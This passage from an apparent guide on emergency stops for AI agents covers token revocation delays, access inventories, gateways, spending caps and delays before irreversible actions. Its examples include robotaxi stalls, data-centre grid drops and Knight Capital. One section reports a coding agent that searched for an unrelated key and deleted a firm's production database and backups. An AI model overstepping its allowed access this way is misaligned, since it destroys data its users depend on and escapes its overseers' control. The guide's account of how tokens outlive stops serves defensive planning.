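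Stopping an agent in an orderly way also requires a quick reply to whoever reports a fault. A clerk who reports one and hears nothing may well pull out a network cable while an administrator is halfway through cancelling the agent's tasks.

### Robotaxis that stop in traffic

Self-driving taxis often deal with uncertainty by stopping. This is usually safe for one car on a quiet street. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

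Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of San Francisco's December 2025 power outage, but requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars waited in the road. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. Lost connections may have contributed, since the outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

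The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that the halted cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first, as a commentary from Stanford CIS points out.

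Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. Its remote staff could help a few cars with separate problems, but this time one event left cars all over the city needing help. The company eventually suspended the service in a more orderly way, telling cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back to their depots in waves.

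A fault in the cars' own system can have the same effect. On 31 March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, China, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. Police said nobody was hurt, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes one passenger who needed more than a dozen calls to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. Traffic made it unsafe to get out, and after an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car away.

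An office with many agents could create a similar jam. Suppose each of 300 agents has a rule to pause and ask a person for help when the bank's system doesn't respond. If the bank goes offline, two clerks receive 300 questions at once. At five minutes per question, the clerks need twelve and a half hours to answer them all, and urgent work may be stuck with the agents who wait longest.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

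Data centres switch to batteries and generators when the grid's voltage dips, to protect their computers. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which led to six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Data centres switched to their backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand.

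*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, traced most of the lost load to a rule that counts voltage dips. Many data centres switch to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, and stay on it until somebody reconnects them to the grid by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours.

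When a grid suddenly loses customers, its power stations are still producing electricity for them. Frequency and voltage rise, and if they rise too far, they can damage equipment or force power stations to disconnect. In 2024 both stayed within safe limits, although operators had to lower the voltage. NERC warns that reconnecting the data centres can also be risky if a large amount of demand returns faster than the grid can supply it.

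A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation for the regional grid operator PJM, reports that about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the demand on PJM's entire grid, moved to backup power after a line fault. When the first data centres left the grid, the voltage rose, which caused others to leave. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and the customers returned within half an hour, according to preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility.

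For the grid, these were largely false stops, because the line's protective equipment had dealt with the fault normally. The chair of PJM's operating committee says in PJM's account that the data centres "are disconnecting too early". But disconnecting early protects an individual owner's expensive computers and has little downside for that owner. Wharton expects a standard in 2027 to specify which voltage dips data centres must tolerate. Until then, cautious settings that suit individual owners can still endanger the grid.

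### What happens after a minute, an hour and a day

A planner can check any system for these dangers by asking what will happen one minute, one hour and one day after it halts, and what must stay on in the meantime. In the first minute, only automatic protection is likely to act. Within an hour, someone on call may respond, but stored air or battery power may also run out. After a day, trouble is more likely to come from missed deadlines, backlogged work and supplies that nobody has replaced.

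| System that halts | After one minute | After one hour | After one day | What must stay on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive of a parked train | The brakes hold | The air pressure is falling and the train may soon roll | The accident is over | Air supply, or enough hand brakes |
| 3,000 MW reactor | 81 MW of heat | 32 MW of heat | 14 MW of heat | Cooling and its power supply |
| Robotaxis in traffic | Cars queue behind them | Ambulances are late and passengers are stuck | Any car that nobody has collected still blocks the road | Contact with remote staff, and the ability to pull over |
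| The wholesaler's mailbox | Invoices stop leaking | Orders and security codes don't arrive | Customers buy elsewhere | Another way to receive the bank's codes |

The last row shows how the answers can change the order of a stop. Suppose the bank emails a security code before it lets a customer cancel a payment. If the office manager suspends the mailbox first, to end the forwarding rule, the code for cancelling the £18,000 payment cannot arrive. Deleting the rule alone would avoid the problem. If nobody can find the rule quickly, the manager can either cancel the payment first, while invoices leak for a few more minutes, or arrange another way to get the code. The payment is nearly three days away, so the manager could reasonably suspend the mailbox and phone the bank.

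The three times are only prompts. The train at Nantes began to roll a little over an hour after the fire, so a check after exactly one hour would have found it standing still. It also helps to ask which reserves are running down and when they will run out. A system with a monthly deadline, such as payroll, also needs a longer interval.

Some systems barely begin to recover within a day. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which would take several days to come back, and the population would have no other supply in the meantime. An outage of this scale is plausible, since a bloom of bacteria in the sea shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026. Stored water is therefore as necessary to a plan for such an agent as a way to switch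 it off.

For most agents, only a few things need to stay on during a stop, including the logs, the record of unfinished tasks and a separate credential for the person who cleans up. It is harder to determine what must keep running in the outside system. Its operator should answer that question, because the deployer may not know what else depends on the system. Whoever decides whether to order the stop should weigh any harm the operator identifies. If the operator can't be reached in an emergency, the deployer should normally revoke the agent's access and leave the outside system running until someone who understands it can say what a halt would do.

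## Listing what the agent can reach and testing each stop

An emergency stop plan begins with a list of every system the agent can act on. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can also change the code of the firm's online shop, which sits on a code host (a service that stores and builds software), and adjust the heating in its rented warehouse. That makes five systems. For each one, the firm needs to record:

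- who owns it, and who runs it from day to day
- what stop it offers
- who can use that stop
- the stop latency
- the residual effects
- how to confirm the halt
- how to resume service

### Finding every system

The agent's list of tools is a good start, but a tool that runs code or opens a browser can reach any system that accepts the agent's credentials. The deployer should therefore check which systems accept each credential. Many services also show an administrator which outside programs have access to the firm's account, which can reveal connections that nobody remembers approving.

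Okta, which manages sign-ins for other firms, sells software that automates part of the search. The software finds unregistered agents by detecting new consent grants, the permissions employees give when they let an outside program into a work account. It covers only Chrome browsers that the employer manages, so it would miss an agent on a personal laptop. Babu describes such a case in *The new JML gap*. A firm laid off an engineer on a Friday, then disabled the engineer's account and wiped the work laptop. On Monday the engineer opened an AI program on a personal laptop, and its connections to the firm's code, files and task tracker still loaded. Babu writes for a company that sells identity software, and the firm is an unnamed customer, so the story illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

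Each sub-agent needs its own entries, because it may hold its own credentials. Access records can help with these entries, because when one program obtains access on behalf of another, Okta can record the chain in the credential, for up to five programs (Okta, 2026). The chain won't show what another firm's agent does with that firm's own accounts, so the deployer has to ask the firm for those entries and write "unknown" if it gets no answer.

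### The table for five systems

The wholesaler keeps its mail, code and cloud accounts with Microsoft, and the latencies in the first three columns come from Microsoft's documentation. The entries in the bank and heating columns are examples, because the actual answers depend on the bank's terms and the building's wiring.

| | Mail account (Exchange Online) | Code host (Azure DevOps) | Cloud account (Azure) | Bank payments | Warehouse heating |
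|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | The bank | The landlord; a contractor runs it |
| Stop available | Disable the agent's account or revoke its sessions | Disable the account and cancel its builds | Disable the agent's identity and end its jobs | Cancel one payment, or withdraw the agent's access | Switch the controller to manual |
| Who can use it | The firm's administrator | The firm's administrator | The firm's administrator | Two named staff, or the bank by phone | The contractor's engineer |
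| Stop latency | Up to 15 minutes with revocation notices; about an hour without | Up to an hour without revocation notices | For most services, until the access token expires, often 60 to 90 minutes | Ask the bank, then test | However long the engineer takes to reach the controls |
| Residual effects | Forwarding rules, sent mail | Scheduled builds, code already live in the shop | Running jobs, open folders, keys the agent created | Payments the bank has accepted | The last temperature setting |
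| How to confirm | A test request fails and no unknown rules remain | A test request fails and no unknown builds remain | A test request fails and no unknown jobs or keys remain | The bank lists the payment as cancelled | A thermometer in the warehouse |
| How to resume | Re-enable the account and allow 35 to 40 minutes | Restore the last good version, then issue new credentials | Create a new identity with fewer permissions | Staff re-enter the genuine payments | The engineer restores the schedule |

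Filling in the table can change the plan. The supplier's payment leaves at six on Friday morning, but under Britain's payment rules a customer generally has the right to cancel a future-dated payment only until the end of the previous business day. A bank can agree different terms with a larger business, but unless the bank confirms a later deadline, the firm should treat Thursday's close of business as the cutoff.

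The heating entry includes a setting that stays in force after the agent loses access. Many building controllers follow a standard called BACnet, which gives each command a priority from 1 to 16. The controller applies the command with the highest priority until somebody withdraws it. If the agent set the warehouse to 2°C and then lost access, the setting would stay, and the pipes might freeze on a cold night. The engineer would have to withdraw the agent's command or override it with a higher-priority one.

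The mail entry shows that a false stop can continue to disrupt work after it is reversed. Microsoft says Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise an account that an administrator has disabled and then re-enabled.

### Why a token can outlive the decision to stop

The latencies in the first three columns come mainly from access tokens, strings that a service accepts in place of a password. Most large online services issue them under a standard called OAuth 2.0, which works roughly like this:

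1. An employee or administrator approves the agent's access.
2. An authorization server, which may belong to the service or to a sign-in company such as Okta, issues an access token and often a refresh token.
3. The agent's program sends the access token with each request.
4. The service checks the token and carries out the request.
5. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token.

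The fourth step largely determines how fast a stop can work. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In the first, the token is only a reference, and the service checks it with the authorization server on every request, so a revocation can take effect at the next request. In the second, the token itself contains the agent's permissions, an expiry time and the authorization server's digital signature. The service can check all of this without contacting the server, which saves time, but it can't detect that an administrator has since disabled the account. API Evangelist (2026), a site about programming interfaces, notes that the signature can't be cancelled once the token is in circulation.

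Suppose the agent receives a self-contained token at 11:05 that lasts for 60 minutes, and the administrator disables its account at 11:21. A copy of the program that is still running can use the token until 12:05, which allows 2,640 more requests at one per second.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce this gap, but the program then has to renew them more often, and every renewal can fail. Microsoft tried this and found that it made services less reliable without removing the risk.

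Refresh tokens last much longer than access tokens. In Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, a refresh token lasts 14 days or more and an access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes, according to Mohammad (2024) in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*. An emergency stop has to deal with both. If it cancels only the access token, the program can use the refresh token to get another within seconds, and if it cancels only the refresh token, the current access token keeps working until it expires.

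An agent can exchange its token for a new one and pass that to a sub-agent. Revoking the original token may not revoke the new one, because the 2020 OAuth standard for such exchanges leaves that choice to each implementation. The administrator may therefore need to revoke the sub-agent's token separately. API keys, which are long passwords for programs, often have no expiry date, so a forgotten one may still work years later.

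### What OAuth revocation does

Lodderstedt and colleagues also define a request that asks the authorization server to cancel a token. Their standard requires servers to support canceling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Even when the authorization server cancels an access token at once, the cancellation may take time to reach other servers, and a service that checks self-contained tokens without contacting the authorization server needs some other way to receive it.

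The request to revoke a token was designed for routine tidying, such as when a user logs out, and has drawbacks in an emergency. It must come from the program that the token belongs to and include the token itself. If ending the agent's program erases the only copy of the token, the firm can't revoke it this way and has to disable the account instead.

The server's reply can also be misleading, because it returns the same success code whether it has revoked a working token or received an invalid one. An administrator who pastes in the wrong string would see a success code while the real token kept working. If the server is temporarily unavailable and returns the code 503, the program must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

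*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that would be more useful in emergencies because it would let a security tool or sign-in company tell an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. The proposal is a draft and not yet a standard, so a planner can't assume that an outside service accepts the request.

### What shared security signals add

A service that checks tokens by itself can still react quickly if somebody notifies it of the revocation. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such notices between organisations, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of them. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which publishes standards for signing in, approved final versions of both in September 2025.

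A sender, often the sign-in company, issues a signed notice about a particular user, session or device. The receiver either gets the notice directly or checks for it regularly, which adds the interval between checks to the latency. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines notices for events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. Its notices about new and active sessions can also help a receiver list live sessions for the inventory.

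*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) lets the sender and receiver decide whether the receiver must act on a notice or may treat it as information. The sender can also leave out the functions for checking a connection's status and sending a test notice. Under a 2024 draft from the OpenID Foundation, a product can support only some uses, such as credential changes without session revocation, and still count as interoperable for those uses. A planner therefore learns very little from the claim that a product "supports CAEP", and the inventory should record which notices the outside service receives and what it does with them.

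In Microsoft's version of the standards, Entra ID notifies Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams when, for example, an administrator disables an account or revokes a user's refresh tokens. If the agent then presents an unexpired token, the service rejects it and sends the program back to Entra ID to sign in again. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but says it can take up to 15 minutes.

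In exchange, Microsoft issues longer-lasting tokens, which can be valid for up to 28 hours, to programs that support these notices. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes "Aren't Necessarily Good". If a notice fails to get through, the token keeps working until it expires, which could be more than a day later.

Coverage also depends on whether the agent signs in with an employee's account or a separate software identity. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the notices cover software identities only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface for mail, files and directory data. The notices don't cover managed identities, which Azure manages so that a program needs no stored password. An agent with a managed identity could therefore keep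 working in the cloud account after the mail service had blocked it.

Removing an account from a group that has access may not take effect for up to a day, so an administrator in a hurry should revoke the account's sessions. Microsoft says that without the notices, Azure DevOps may take up to an hour to react to a deleted account.

### Okta's three switches

Sign-in companies now sell kill switches for agents. Okta's product page promises an instant one "across every connected system". Okta's support page describes a slower procedure in which an administrator has to disable three things by hand:

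1. The agent's record in Okta, which holds its identity.
2. The linked application, through which people get access to the agent.
3. The authorization server that issues the agent's access tokens.

After all three steps, the agent can't get new tokens, but the tokens it already has keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them separately. Nothing triggers the procedure automatically. Okta tells customers who need a fast response to set up alerts and write instructions for staff.

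The third step, disabling the authorization server, also stops any other programs that use it from renewing their access. Giving each important agent its own authorization server avoids this. Relying on the agent's digital keys is also risky, because Okta lets an administrator deactivate a key only if the agent has at least two. Deleting the agent's record in Okta doesn't delete the agent in the software that runs it.

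Okta's announcements go further than its support page. Okta has described a feature that can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. Its release notes for November 2026 also describe a change to Agent Gateway, a service that agents can use to reach outside tools. In the preview version, the gateway refuses requests from an agent that an administrator has deactivated, even if its token hasn't expired, and logs each refusal. This closes the gap only for requests that pass through the gateway, so an agent connected directly to the bank would be unaffected.

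GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes a "permanent kill switch" that prevents agents from delegating work, but, as with Okta, existing tokens remain valid until they expire. A buyer should ask any supplier what happens to a token it issued one minute before the stop.

### What agent developers disclose

Public documents often don't answer such questions. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agent products at the end of 2025. They recorded 45 kinds of information about each product from public documents and asked its developer for corrections.

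The survey found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others, Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, can run autonomously but had no documented stop. Some business platforms offered only a stop for all agents at once, or the option to withdraw the whole deployment. On those platforms, a firm with one faulty agent and twenty useful ones would have to stop all twenty-one, which makes people slower to act.

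The researchers also looked for public information on eight safety categories for each agent and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. Twelve agents had either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Only seven had published, stable details that an outside website could use to recognise their traffic, and six used browser labels resembling those of an ordinary Chrome user. An outside operator may therefore be unable to block a particular agent, even if the deployer phones to ask for help.

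The index is based on documents, not tests, so a stop may exist without being documented, and a documented stop may not work. Only four developers gave substantive comments, and products have changed since.

### Testing one stop

A test gives better evidence for the inventory than a supplier's description. An undated post by a practitioner, michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, reports a result that Microsoft's documentation said should not occur. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdown drills that measure response time and check that revocation worked. For one system, a drill could go as follows:

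1. Put harmless work in the queue. At the bank, this could be a £1 payment between the firm's own accounts, due in two days. In the mail service, it could be a rule that forwards messages to a test mailbox.
2. Give the agent's program a new access token, and have it send a harmless request every ten seconds, such as asking for an account balance.
3. Announce the decision to stop and note the time. The person named in the inventory then carries out the stop, using only the written instructions.
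4. Keep sending requests until the service refuses them, and continue past the token's expiry in case the program can get another.
5. Note the time of the last accepted request, then check what happened to the queued work.

Suppose the program receives a 60-minute token at 13:59, the decision to stop it comes at 14:00 and the administrator disables the account at 14:06. If the service accepts the program's last request at 14:59, the latency is 59 minutes. It could have been longer if the program had renewed its token at 14:05, because the program could then have kept working until 15:05. The inventory should therefore allow for a worst case of 66 minutes, which is the six minutes of human work plus the full 60 minutes of the token.

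If the £1 payment is still due after the service has refused new requests, the entry needs a separate instruction for cancelling payments. Each sub-agent needs its own test, because its token may still work after the main agent's access is revoked.

One successful test can be luck, especially when notices between services sometimes arrive late. Suppose ten tests all finish within 15 minutes. If 26% of stops took longer than that, ten such results in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. For a dangerous system, the firm should test more often or plan for the slower limit, which is the time it takes for the agent's access to expire on its own.

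### Signs of a bad inventory

A finished table can still be useless. These signs suggest that nobody could rely on it at 11:20 on a Tuesday:

- **The agent shares an account with people.** Revoking its access also stops the clerks, and the logs can't show who scheduled a payment. The agent should have its own account.
- **An entry has no test date, or gives the latency as "immediate".** Somebody has probably copied it from a sales page.
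- **Every entry names the same stop.** This is often the agent's own dashboard, which may end the program but leaves the outside systems alone.
- **The residual effects are blank.** The person who filled in the table may not have looked for scheduled work or changed settings.
- **One person can use every stop.** The plan fails if that person is on holiday or can't sign in. A deputy needs separate access, and needs to have used it in a test.
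- **A credential has no matching entry.** The agent can probably reach a system that the list has missed.

"No stop available" is an acceptable entry if someone has asked the operator and checked. The firm then knows to restrict what the agent can do in that system before anything goes wrong.

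## Limiting the damage where the other side offers no stop

Where an operator offers no stop, the deployer has to set limits on its own side of the connection. The deployer can give the agent access that lapses unless somebody renews it, pass every request through a gateway, cap how fast and how much the agent can act, delay irreversible actions, and prepare actions to offset harm afterwards. All of these measures slow or interrupt legitimate work, so it helps to first estimate how much harm the agent could do without them.

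### Calculating the exposure

Suppose an American online shop has an agent that pays refunds. Software that the agent can't alter limits it to 20 payments a minute of at most $500 each, so it can pay out no more than $10,000 a minute. If the agent starts paying the wrong people, it can continue until somebody notices and the payment company refuses its next request. This gives an upper limit on the damage:

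exposure = actions per minute × value per action × minutes until refusal

The last term is the time to detect the problem plus the stop latency. If staff need 3 minutes to notice and the agent's access token can take another 10 to expire, the exposure is 20 × $500 × 13 = $130,000. The table shows how different changes affect the exposure.

| Change | Minutes until refusal | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
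| None (10-minute token) | 13 | $130,000 |
| 1-minute token | 4 | $40,000 |
| Refusal as soon as staff notice | 3 | $30,000 |
| 2 payments a minute, 10-minute token | 13 | $13,000 |
| Daily cap of $25,000, 10-minute token | 2.5 | $25,000 |

With a one-minute token, most of the remaining exposure comes from the time it takes someone to notice the problem. Even an instant refusal would save only another $10,000. The daily cap limits the loss before anyone notices, because the agent reaches it after two and a half minutes. This makes a cap particularly useful at night.

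The formula holds only if the rate and the value are enforced limits. An agent that usually makes 20 payments a minute may be able to make 2,000. The formula must also include every copy of the agent, since five sub-agents with separate limits would have five times the exposure. If a daily cap resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong at 23:57 could pay out $25,000 before midnight and another $25,000 just after. Applying the cap to payments over the previous 24 hours avoids this.

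The result is the value the agent can move, which may be more than the final loss because the shop may recover some of the money. For harms with no obvious price, the deployer can count something else, such as customer records exposed per minute.

### Access that lapses unless renewed

A short-lived token is most useful when the agent can't renew it. The deployer can have a separate program renew the token only while monitoring looks normal or a person on duty has recently confirmed that all is well. The deployer can then stop the agent by letting the token expire, which works even if the network fails, as with the chip licences.

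Short-lived tokens interrupt service when a renewal fails. A 10-minute token needs 144 renewals a day, and a 1-minute token needs 1,440. If one renewal in 10,000 fails, an agent will lose access about once every ten weeks with the 10-minute token and about once a week with the 1-minute token. Renewing well before expiry leaves time for a second attempt.

When short-lived credentials fail to limit the damage, it is typically because the agent's program holds a refresh token and renews its own access, or because someone has left a long-lived key where the agent can find it. The operator may also not offer short-lived credentials. A bank, for example, might issue only a key that lasts a year, in which case the deployer needs a gateway.

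### When the power to pause lapses

It is dangerous when the stop expires instead of the agent's access. Balancer is an exchange that runs as programs on blockchains. Users deposit digital currencies in shared pools, and others trade against them. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in some of these pools and took more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* puts the total at about $128.6 million.

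The exchange Balancer had deliberately limited its own power to intervene. Its *Emergency Pause* explains that nobody, including Balancer, could pause the original version-2 contracts more than three months after launch. Later pools had a six-month window. In 2024 *BIP-585*, a proposal to Balancer's voting members, recommended a four-year window for a new type of pool, v6. It argued that pausing could have prevented all the losses from a theft the year before. It also warned that someone might coerce the people who held this power into halting trade for a long time, although users could still withdraw their money during a pause.

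When the attack came, Balancer could still pause its v6 pools, but the pause window of the older v5 pools had expired. Rekt's *Balancer*, an article on a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, reports that an automated monitoring service triggered the emergency controls within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every v6 pool Balancer could pause was frozen a minute later. The v5 pools bore the main loss, according to ForkLog's summary of Balancer's preliminary findings. Even if Balancer could have paused them, doing so after 20 minutes might not have saved everything in them.

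A deployer whose agent keeps money in such a system should record when each stop expires and move the money before then. A deployer that can't do this can still limit how much it leaves there. The exposure formula doesn't help, because the attacker is acting through the exchange's own code and the whole balance is at risk.

At Lido, another blockchain service, the rules in *Circuit breaker* require anyone who holds the power to pause to send a regular "heartbeat", which also serves as a drill. A holder who misses the deadline loses the power and can't restore it alone. This removes people who have lost their keys or stopped paying attention, but if every holder misses the deadline, the service has no emergency pause. A firm that copies the idea should have the system warn several people well before the last deadline.

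### A gateway for every request

A gateway is a program that sits between the agent and the outside systems. It holds the real credentials, such as the bank's key, which is valid for a year, and the agent gets a pass that works only at the gateway. To make a payment, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which checks it against the deployer's rules before sending it to the bank.

The gateway gives the deployer a fast way to stop new requests even when the bank offers none. An administrator changes one setting, and the gateway refuses whatever the agent sends next. The gateway can also refuse only some actions, so during an alarm the shop could let its agent look up orders but not pay refunds.

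The gateway becomes a point of failure for every system the agent reaches through it. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The deployer has to decide in advance whether to block requests during that time or let them through unchecked. Blocking is usually right for payments, because an attacker has a reason to break a gateway that lets requests through when it fails.

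To keep the agent from going around the gateway, the firm should remove every direct credential from the machines the agent can read, and configure the network so that those machines can reach outside systems only through the gateway. The firm should also place the gateway between the agent's other software and the outside systems. Otherwise, a program could turn one approved request into a thousand after the gateway has checked it.

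### Caps on rate and value

Caps can limit the value of a single action, the number of actions in a period, or their total value. A £5,000 cap on single payments would have blocked the wholesaler's £18,000 payment, but an agent could get around it by making four payments of £4,500. A cap on the daily total would catch those as well.

A daily cap can block legitimate refunds on unusual days. If the shop's average refund is $60, a $25,000 cap allows about 416 refunds a day, which may be enough until a product recall brings in 2,000 claims. A firm can set the cap a little above the total for its busiest normal day and name someone who may raise it. It should also set an alarm at, say, half the cap, so that staff can check whether the demand is genuine before the payments stop.

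### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the events in an order against the firm, which settled without admitting or denying the findings.

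The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers, and no one checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that switched it on. The function had originally counted completed trades to determine when to stop. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so on 1 August it kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled.

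From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. It had warnings and limits, but none of them could block an order:

- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account where the unexplained positions piled up had a $2 million limit that nothing enforced. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, so at an even pace it would have passed the limit in about a second.
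- The main monitoring tool relied on a person watching it. It did not display the limits, and it fell behind during heavy trading.

Knight's technology staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

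The SEC points to a control that Knight lacked, which would have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Knight did check orders, but before they reached the faulty program, which was the last one before the market. A limit on the size of each order would not have helped much, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares.

The final loss can differ from the value an agent moves. Knight had bought and sold real shares, so it could trade out of the positions, and its $460 million loss was about 7% of their value. A firm that sends $130,000 to fraudsters may lose nearly all of it.

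### Why the broker controls the limits

The SEC brought the case under its 2010 market access rule, which applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers access through their own connection. Knight paid $12 million, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

As the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject

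- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset total for credit or capital
- orders beyond suitable limits on price or size, singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer may want to raise its own limit so it can trade more, or may not know that its software has gone wrong. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker may use an exchange's tools, but it has to control them itself and check that they work.

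The deployer of an agent is in a similar position to the broker. The agent sends requests as a customer would, the outside system receives them as an exchange would, and the deployer is the last party in between that can refuse them. The rule therefore suggests that neither the agent nor the clerk who asks it to work faster should be able to raise the agent's caps, and that the deployer should not rely entirely on the outside system's limits. SEC staff say a broker that uses separate controls for several exchanges has to coordinate them. An agent that uses three banks raises the same problem, because a $25,000 limit at each bank allows $75,000 in total.

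SEC staff expect brokers to base each limit on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, to record the reasons, and to keep checking that the limit still makes sense. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' own regulatory body, lists weaknesses including unreasonable limits, temporary increases that don't return to the old value, and reliance on suppliers' tools that the firm doesn't understand. The shop could avoid the second weakness by giving every increase an end date. If a manager raises the refund cap to $100,000 for a product recall, the cap should return to $25,000 automatically the following week.

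### A delay before irreversible actions

Rate limits and caps do little against an agent that needs only one request to do serious harm. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Press reports such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* draw on a post by the firm's founder, Jer Crane.

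The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it could also delete live data. The agent sent one request, which took nine seconds and removed the database and its backups from the firm's account.

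A token that expired after one minute would still have been valid nine seconds later, and a limit of one request a minute would have let the deletion through. A cap on value would not have applied, because the deletion involved no amount. The agent used a key it had found on the machine, so it would have bypassed a gateway. A key with narrower permissions could have prevented the deletion, but once an agent had permission to delete, PocketOS needed a delay between the request and its effect.

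Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that deletions made through the company's website already waited 48 hours and could be undone, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes at once. Railway announced on 1 May, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that it had extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

The delay has to be longer than the time people need to notice the problem and cancel the action. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so even an hour's delay would probably have been enough in his case. For an action taken on a Friday evening, the delay might have to last until Monday.

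If the provider offers no delay, the deployer can build one. The gateway can hold each deletion in a queue and notify a named person, or the agent can only mark data for deletion, and a separate program with its own credential can delete it two days later. The shop could queue refunds in a similar way. If it held each payment for 30 minutes, it could cancel all 260 payments that the agent might request in 13 minutes, and the exposure would fall from $130,000 to nothing. But every customer would wait an extra half hour for a refund.

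Delaying a deletion can also prolong harm. If the wholesaler had to wait 48 hours to delete the public folder, strangers could keep downloading its invoices. Blocking access immediately and delaying only the permanent deletion is safer. Delays also fail when nobody reads the notices, or when the agent has permission to skip the wait, for instance by emptying the recycle bin.

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the background. Crane says that Railway's keys could not be limited to particular tasks or environments, and that his latest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed, but the process for creating a key didn't make that option clear. He also says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the data. More than 30 hours after the deletion, though, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery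 was possible. Because a deployer may not know during an emergency whether an action is reversible, it should classify actions by reversibility beforehand.

### Compensating actions and the saga pattern

When an action has already taken effect, the remaining option is to offset it. Database designers do this for long processes with the saga pattern, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A database can normally treat several changes as one unit and cancel them all if any of them fails, but only by keeping other users away from the data. That is impractical for work that takes hours, and impossible across several companies' systems. A saga instead completes each step separately and pairs it with a second step, called a compensating step, that can offset it.

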